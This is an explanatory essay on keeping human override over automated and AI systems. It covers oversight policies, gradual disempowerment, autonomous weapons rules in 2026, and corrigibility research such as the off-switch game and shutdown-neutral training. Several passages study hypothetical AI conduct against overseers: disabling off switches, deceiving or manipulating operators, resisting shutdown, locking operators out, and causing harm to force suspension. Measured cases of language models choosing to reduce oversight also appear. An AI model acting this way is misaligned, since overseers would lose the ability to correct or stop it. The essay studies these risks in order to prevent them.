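Institutions that worry about automated decisions often assign a person to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that do this and found that they assume abilities people mostly lack, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it. Green argues that besides letting errors through, these policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because they promise oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require evidence that its overseers can do what the agency expects of them.

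Combining a person with a machine can just as easily produce the weaknesses of both as the strengths, or create new weaknesses such as a clumsy handover. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) trace part of the trouble with human oversight to the belief that, because people and machines are good at different things, a combination will have the strengths of both. They recommend treating the person and the machine as a single system and deciding what the person is there to do. The person might be there to correct errors, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong. Each role needs different working conditions. A clerk who is there to listen to a distressed applicant needs patience and plenty of time, but these wouldn't help her spot a faulty score.

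The evidence on whether people improve decisions is mixed. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people have to decide when to trust the AI, and someone who is good at the task is also more likely to recognise a bad suggestion.

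People can catch a system's errors when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who decided which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some of them wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for disagreeing. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, depend strongly on context or ethical judgement, or can't yet be verified automatically.

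In other cases, the person mainly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for lacking an adequate way to address drivers' complacency. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

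The driver was at fault, and a more attentive driver might have prevented the pedestrian's death. But Uber had assigned one person to watch for rare failures in a machine that usually works, a task that research since the 1940s suggested people do badly. Blaming her does little to protect other pedestrians unless the company also changes the task.

Companies can also avoid responsibility by changing how they describe a system. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist quoted in The Indian Express, says companies call a system autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, and a mere tool that someone misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Narayanan and Kapoor would hold companies responsible for harm their agents do even if nobody intended it, which would at least place liability on the party that sets the reviewers' workload.

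An organisation can find out which kind of overseer it has by planting errors. Airport security services project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to measure how many their screeners miss. The invented office could prepare 50 harmful decisions and slip them into the reviewers' queue over a month, without telling the reviewers which ones they were. If the reviewers stopped 40, the assumed catch rate of 80% would have some support. If they stopped 5 and also rejected a tenth of the sound decisions, their signatures would protect only the office, because they would be doing no better than chance.

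## Why people hand over the final decision

If the invented office tested its reviewers with planted errors and found that they did no better than chance, it could give them fewer cases and better information, or it could dismiss them. Dismissing them is cheaper, and may even look like the responsible choice if the software is usually right. Through a series of decisions like this, people can lose the ability to override a system even if no system resists them.

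### How a city could lose its override

Suppose the 20 operators of the hypothetical grid controller suspend it nine times in two years, and an audit finds that five of the suspensions were unnecessary. The city keeps four operators and saves the money it paid the other 16.

Neighbouring cities then dismiss all their operators and sell cheaper electricity. The steelworks threatens to move, so the city dismisses its last four operators. This kind of competition is fairly weak between grids, because most households can't choose which city supplies them. It is much stronger between armies and between trading firms, where a firm that waits for a person's approval loses the trade to one that doesn't.

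Over the next few years the former operators retire, the local college closes its course for lack of students, and the manufacturer stops making manual control desks. The suspend button still works, but pressing it would now do far more damage than before. Suppose that, even counting the wages it saves, the controller leaves the city $2 million a year worse off than careful operators would. If the council plans ten years ahead, returning to manual control would save $20 million over that period. Switching back in the first year would cost $1 million in overtime, so it is clearly worthwhile. By the tenth year, switching back would cost $50 million in blackouts, recruitment and training, so the council would do better to keep the controller unless the annual loss exceeded $5 million, even though it would never knowingly have installed a system that bad.

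Regaining control would now be so difficult that the city's situation comes close to loss of control, even by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition. One of Clark's four responses to an override was for a system to make itself indispensable, but in this city it was people who made the controller indispensable.

The council could have made the automated system easier to stop by running the grid by hand one night a month. Organisations do sometimes maintain manual skills as a backup. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped in the late 1990s, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. But such practice is easy to cut because it costs money every year and its benefit shows only in a crisis.

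### Measurable goals and lost skills

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious system surprising its creators, and he described two other ways things could go wrong.

In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often different from what they want. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime. People replace the bad measures they notice, but the systems also get better at satisfying each new measure, and it becomes harder to tell whether life is improving. Eventually any large reform has to overcome many systems that are all optimising the existing measures. For example, if the council in the invented city scored its controller on complaints, the controller might learn to cut off the districts whose residents rarely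 complain. The council would see complaints fall and conclude that the service had improved.

The second scenario involves systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while people are choosing which systems to keep. These systems would cooperate until a war, a natural disaster or another crisis in which many automated systems failed together and people could not manage without them. The systems do resist people in this scenario, but earlier delegation would make that resistance much more dangerous. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that its wording could lead readers to overlook the role of force. He argued that any army worth having would be robotic by that stage.

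Machine-learning engineers do repair bad measures, and a sceptic could reasonably expect them to continue. The disagreement is largely about whether they will fix the underlying problem or patch each failure as it appears, which is enough only if people can still recognise the next failure.

Christiano later explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why delegation might become impossible to reverse. Once people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system they have created is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. The lack of an alternative could be enough to prevent a reversal by itself. The invented council has no alternative to its controller, although the controller has never resisted anyone.

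In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell calls the loss of skills "enfeeblement". Until now, he argues, people could keep a civilisation going only by teaching its knowledge and skills to the next generation, an effort he puts at about a trillion person-years in total. Machines that can run civilisation remove that need. For any one person, years of study may seem pointless if a machine already has the skill, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its independence. Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural, since no technical design can make people want to learn.

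Losing skills threatens people's ability to override a system only when they need those skills to judge its work and to manage without it. Few people can now weave cloth or shoe a horse, and this hasn't made them lose control of their lives. A city's power operators can safely forget how to draw load charts by hand, but they still need to know how to restore power after a blackout.

### Institutions that no longer need people

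Voters and customers would presumably object before matters went this far, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that their objections would carry less and less weight.

People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without their work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason becomes much weaker if AI systems do the work and the companies that run them pay most of the taxes. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in another. For instance, a company that no longer depends on its workers can spend more on lobbying and use its influence to weaken the laws that protect them.

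Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without a single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of this, in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, and people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Because no single agent or event causes the harm, much of the prevention has to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs.

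One objection is that people could live on what they own instead of what they earn. If AI systems did as their owners asked, shareholders and pension funds would still direct the economy. But many people own very little, and ownership has value only while a government enforces it. The disagreement is over whether governments would keep enforcing it for people they no longer need.

Retired people are a better counterexample. They supply little labour, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway's government receives a large income from oil and gas but does not neglect its citizens. States evidently have reasons to serve their people besides needing their labour. However, these protections developed while governments needed most of the population to work, and nobody knows how long they would last if that need disappeared.

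The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He points out that economists have long studied what happens when people hire others to act for them, and have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. For example, few patients could check a surgeon's work, but competition between surgeons, professional reputations and the courts give them some protection. This is good reason to doubt that delegation must end badly. The protection is weaker if the competitors, the inspectors and the courts' expert witnesses are all copies of the same AI model, because they may share the same faults.

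A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume, in their gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI development needs chip factories, power stations, investors and skilled staff, and a society in which millions of people had lost their incomes might stop supplying them. Falling demand, strikes or a new government could halt the process halfway.

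Whether that happened would depend on when the disruption came. A strike is powerful only while companies still need the strikers. Early disruption would slow the shift to AI, but if it came after AI had replaced most workers, people would have little left to withhold. There is no precedent for judging which is more likely, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much stronger as an account of incentives than as a forecast.

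The incentives are clearest in the use of force. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Automated forces would remove that risk. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

### Why armies remove the operator

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't have to look like a robot soldier or even use AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Autonomous weapons work by destroying things and killing people. Some are designed to identify people as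 targets, which endangers any civilian who matches the target profile, even one who isn't an obstacle to anything.

Armies have three main reasons for removing the operator. The most familiar is speed. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them, and mentions that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It cites the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons. This is competitive delegation, because each army's fear that the other will remove its operators gives it a reason to remove its own. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop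 for critical operational decisions.

Jamming is the second reason. An enemy can block the radio link between a drone and its operator, so the designer has to decide what the drone does when it loses the signal. If it returns home, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Letting it carry on protects it from jamming, but means that nobody can call it back. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian drone first deployed in February 2025, can operate without radio control, and it can reportedly choose its own targets.

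The third reason is that one operator may have too many decisions to review. Just Security quotes the manufacturer Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Suppose one operator commands 60 drones and each proposes a target once a minute. She has one second for each decision. Allowing ten minutes for each, as a careful reviewer might want, would require 600 operators and remove much of the advantage of cheap drones.

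Some weapons could already operate with less human involvement than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. That restraint is valuable, but an army whose human override depends on a policy can lose the override by changing the policy, perhaps while it is losing a war.

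Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that keeping a human "in the loop" is the wrong standard. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that even conventional weapons don't have the continuous oversight the phrase suggests. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so the human judgement that matters comes before firing. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but a gunner knows where she is aiming. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

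The earlier judgement can also become outdated. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the commander's decision, or who would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

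### The drone that never killed its operator

In 2023, news outlets around the world, including TWZ in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The reports came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower he used to send orders.

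None of this took place, even in a simulation. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. In Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had run such a simulation.

The story vividly illustrates how a person becomes an obstacle, so it's easy to mistake for evidence. A thought experiment can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a real drone. The simulated jobs and real incidents of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, though none of them involved a weapon.

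### When most of the targets are harmless

Even when a weapon works exactly as its designers intended, most of the people it attacks can be harmless. Suppose an army uses a classifier to look for attackers in a city district of 100,000 people, 10 of whom are attackers. The classifier flags 99% of attackers (its sensitivity) and one in 1,000 harmless people (a false-alarm rate of 0.1%).

Suppose a district has 100,000 people, 10 of whom are attackers, and a classifier flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of harmless people. It will flag about 10 attackers and 100 harmless people, so about 91% of the people it labels as threats are harmless. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.9%, because the classifier is right about nearly everyone in the district.

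| Invented case | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers, as above | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| The classifier finds every attacker | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 of the 100,000 are attackers | 990 | 99 | 9% |
| Nobody is an attacker | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Greater sensitivity hardly helps, because the harmless people outnumber the attackers by about 10,000 to one. The proportion of attackers in the population, known as the base rate, matters far more. The same classifier that flags mostly harmless people in a quiet district flags mostly attackers where attackers are common. A test on a military range full of mock enemies is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians the weapon would endanger in a city.

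A second check with the same error rates would clear nearly all of the 100 harmless people and keep about 98% of the attackers flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But mistakes are rarely independent. If the classifier flags a farmer because his spade looks like a rifle from above, an operator who sees the same picture may agree, especially if the screen has already labelled him a threat. She would need separate information, such as a call to someone on the ground, and time to get it. She loses these first when events move fast, communications are jammed or there are many targets to check.

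### The rules in late 2026

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

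The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. They already had a report from a group of governmental experts with agreed "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

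According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a few opponents can block a treaty most members want. The talks ended in a compromise on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

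US policy on autonomous weapons rests on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the same department) summarises the central requirement as ensuring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Just Security still infers that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the department has never said so directly.

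The 2023 wording may no longer be current. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or modify it significantly without government approval. This is meant to prevent a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war, but it also deliberately removes the developer's override, so only the government's own people could stop a system that went wrong.

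Congress has considered firmer limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the US and Chinese presidents have also agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI. Sky News Arabia reports in *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* that he gave no details of a written text or of any way to verify compliance. Without verification, neither army can be sure that the other has kept its human operators, so each still has a competitive reason to remove its own.

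The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for autonomous warfare should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an attack cheaper to mount than to stop. The command is still a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that some of the powers its founders want may need new legislation.

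The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), though the sample is too small to represent the other projects.

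## Designing systems that accept correction

Policies that keep a person in charge of a machine depend on the machine stopping when told to. Researchers have tried to ensure this by changing the system's objective so that it has less reason to interfere. Some would make the system unsure of its objective, others would remove its preference about when it stops, and at least one developer trains its models to explain why they should accept human decisions.

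### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want, rather than giving them a fixed objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, analyzes how such a system would treat its own off switch.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It moves first and can do one of three things:

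- act at once, which amounts to disabling the off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game between a human and a robot in which the value of an action is set at random before either player moves. The human knows this value, while the robot knows only the probabilities. The robot aims to get the human whatever she values, so the two players want the same thing and differ only in what they know.

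Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the human always judges correctly, the robot's choices are worth:

- act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch off: 0
- defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action when it is bad and allows it when it is good. If she presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was worth −10, so it has no reason to stop her. This holds whatever the exact numbers are, because deferring to a perfect judge gives the robot the action's value or zero, whichever is higher, and on average that can't be worse than either alternative.

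Real people make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability *q*, she allows a good action with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. Deferring is then worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4. Acting without her is worth 2 points, so deferring is better only if *q* is above 0.6. If she is right 55% of the time, which is better than chance, the robot would still do better to act without her.

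The threshold equals the robot's confidence that the action is good. If that confidence is *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). Deferring is therefore worth 10(*q* − *p*) more than acting, so a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to someone it considers more likely to be right than itself. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident, with a person who is right 90% of the time.

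| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

A robot that learns from people's choices should become more confident over time, and each gain in confidence weakens its reason to defer. A robot with a fixed objective is the extreme case. Its *p* is 1, so it gains nothing by deferring and loses points whenever the person makes a mistake. Clark argues that a system with a settled goal has reason to weaken an override, but accepts that the opposite holds for a system that is genuinely uncertain, as long as its confidence is accurate and people are rational enough.

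If the robot's 99% confidence is accurate, people are better off when it acts. If the robot is right only 70% of the time in such cases, acting is worth 4 points and deferring is worth 6, but the robot still calculates that it should act. People observing the robot may be unable to tell whether its confidence is accurate.

The severity of a possible mistake also matters. If a bad action were worth −1,000 points instead of −10, the 99% confident robot's expected score would be −0.1 if it acted and about 7.9 if it deferred to the same person. A system that takes rare disasters into account can therefore have reason to defer for much longer. But this works only if its possible objectives include those disasters, and designers may have left them out.

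*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the human tells the robot something about her preferences and the robot estimates the rest with a machine-learning model. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, and even then it may disable it. The practical advice is to avoid learning methods that produce a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. The analysis covers only one exchange, so it doesn't address how the robot's uncertainty might shrink over a long relationship.

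In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the original result. The first is that a robot might not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, by its own estimate, if the agent maximises expected value and updates its beliefs correctly. Agents that treat risk differently can refuse free information. In the example with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.9, a robot that cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would switch itself off, because even a good judge might let a bad action through. A robot that cared only about its chance of scoring 10 would act, because acting gives it a 60% chance and deferring only 54%.

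Neth's other objection is that even a robot that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Someone may press the switch by accident, in a panic, or because they have misunderstood the situation. The original result allows for some such mistakes, since it requires only that the human be "not too irrational", but the robot decides where that limit lies.

The game also assumes that the robot's goal is already to give the human what the human wants. Designers who could reliably train a system to have that goal would have solved much of the problem.

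### Corrigibility and the reward for shutting down

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or manipulate them. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015), which Thorstad quotes. In slightly simplified form, a corrigible system:

1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
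2. does not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A system could easily meet the first requirement and fail the rest. If the invented grid controller stopped whenever the operators pressed "suspend" but showed them only reassuring readings, it would meet the first requirement but not the second.

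An obvious way to get a system to accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down. Suppose a controller scores 100 points for an uninterrupted evening and 40 if the operators suspend it, and the engineers add a bonus for being suspended.

| Invented bonus | Score if suspended | Score if uninterrupted | What the controller gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 100 | Preventing a suspension |
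| 60 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 70 | 110 | 100 | Causing a suspension |

With the largest bonus, the controller might black out a district to get the operators to suspend it. The middle bonus seems right only on evenings when a suspension would lose exactly 60 points. On a mild evening, when it would lose only 20, the controller would get 140 points with the same bonus if it were suspended and 100 if it carried on.

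Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that changes with the circumstances, so that carrying on and shutting down always have the same expected value. The system then has no incentive to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it also gains nothing from having a working button. If the button's wire broke and a repair took 1 point of effort, the invented controller would leave it broken. If it wrote new software to run part of the grid, it would have no reason to include a button. It would therefore fail the third and fourth requirements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to have a reason to keep its switch, because earlier work had achieved indifference at best.

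### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Elliott Thornley's shutdown theorem applies to agents that have a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed, so he proposes training agents without that preference. He wants them to meet a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from when an agent starts until it shuts down. Under POST, the agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

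An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose the invented controller can run until six or until midnight, and can do its job well or badly in either case. If it were indifferent between a short run and a bad long run, even a small improvement to the long run would make it choose the long run. Under POST, it prefers a good long run to a bad one, but has no preference between the short run and either long run. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Clark acknowledges that his argument about overrides doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, because it assumes that an agent can rank all outcomes on one scale.

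When an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, POST implies that it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. In practice, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley argues that in that case, given some further conditions, a POST agent will follow a rule he calls Neutrality+. The agent adds up how well an option would do at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. The table applies this rule to the controller's earlier choice between complying and spending 5 points to cut the chance of a suspension from 20% to 5%.

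| Invented option | Score if suspended | Score if uninterrupted | Expected score | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 40 | 100 | 88 | 140 |
| Make suspension less likely | 35 | 95 | 92 | 130 |

An ordinary controller interferes because doing so has the higher expected score. A neutral controller complies because interfering would lose it 5 points at either length and gain nothing that the rule counts. The neutral controller behaves roughly like a person who is certain that she cannot change her chance of dying.

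The rule removes the incentive to pay for a longer run, but it doesn't rule out interference that pays for itself. If locking the operators' accounts also freed enough computing power to add a point at both lengths, the neutral controller would lock them. (The rule also says nothing when the two options allow different lengths, for instance when interference would make a suspension impossible.)

### Training agents to be neutral

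In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to many grids and to a language model. In each grid, an agent moves around collecting coins until its steps run out, and it can press a button that gives it more steps.

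The training runs the agent through the same grid 32 times and pays less for a length that it has chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length, and *k* is how many lengths the grid offers. *m* is the most the agent could collect at that length, so a length gets no advantage from having bigger coins. λ is a constant below 1, set at 0.9 for the grids. If the agent has made two long runs in a grid with two lengths, a third long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward and a short one earns 1.11 times. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time.

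Cullen and colleagues then measured neutrality and usefulness on grids and prompts that the systems had not seen in training. Neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have reached in the length it chose. PPO and A2C are two standard training methods.

| System | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
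|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Grid agent (PPO) | Neutral | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | Neutral | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model | Neutral | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The neutral grid agents did better than the ordinary ones on new grids but worse on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorising the training grids. The language model was small (Llama-3.2-3B), and its task was a multiple-choice question about coins and a button.

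Another test came closer to the real concern by giving the language model an option that would influence a human overseer and reduce oversight. The ordinary model chose it in 91 of 100 prompts and the neutral model in 47. The drop is large, but a fully neutral model should never have chosen it, because the other option offered more reward for a given length. A model that had learned to pick at random would also choose it about half the time.

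Another version of the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a clearer result. Language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

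Thornley intends neutrality as a backstop, so that a system with the wrong objective would at least not resist being switched off. This helps only if neutrality is easier to train reliably than good objectives. Thornley expects it to be, because a run's length is easy to observe and the condition is simple. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future work.

### What neutrality costs

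Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up useful work and that the usefulness score does not measure this loss. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both score 1.00 for usefulness. If the larger coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Since the larger coin could be worth any amount, there is no limit to how much a neutral agent might lose.

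He compares the neutral agent to someone who concludes that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that pressing the button would give it more time to do good work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They adopted it because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the preference they were trying to remove. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ can also be useful in that everyday sense, but the team has not yet tested this.

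The practical drawback of neutrality depends on who decides how long a system runs. If the operators of the invented grid start and stop the controller, it seldom has to extend its own run, so neutrality would be a small drawback. It would be a larger one for a system that has to maintain itself. During a storm, a neutral controller running on a backup battery would have no reason to work on reconnecting itself to the mains. Its engineers would have to reconnect it or accept that it might shut down when they needed it most.

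Thorstad finds the case for shutdown resistance unproven, so he also suspects that designers may be giving up performance for protection they don't need. His doubt is a reason to measure how strongly a system resists shutdown before accepting a large loss of performance. That reason is weaker where a failure would be permanent, because the city could not recover if the measurement turned out to be wrong.

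### Shutdown as a goal

Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off, an idea that Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and later Goldstein and Robinson, had also explored. The AI's second goal is the task people want done, which it works on as long as it can't reach its off switch. If it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, it can also reach the switch, and it shuts itself down.

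The design uses two sandboxes, which are environments that confine software, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch is just outside it. The designers try to ensure that any ability that would worry them also gives the AI a way to the switch:

- If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can create a public web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits.
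- If they worry about manipulation, they can supply puzzles about what people think and want. These have to be easier than manipulating an actual person, and solving them opens the inner sandbox.

In the invented city, the engineers could store the controller's shutdown command in the same protected file as the operators' passwords. A controller that learned to lock the operators out would then also have learned to shut itself down.

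One advantage of this approach over most others is that nobody has to notice that the AI has become dangerous or find the courage to stop it. That matters because people may misjudge an AI's abilities, or keep it running because it is profitable.

The main difficulty is foreseeing every dangerous ability. If the designers miss one, the AI may acquire it without being able to reach the switch, and could then use that ability to get itself switched off in some harmful way. For example, a hypothetical controller that couldn't reach its shutdown command might cut power to a hospital to get its operators to suspend it. But if the switch is too easy to reach, the AI shuts down before doing any useful work.

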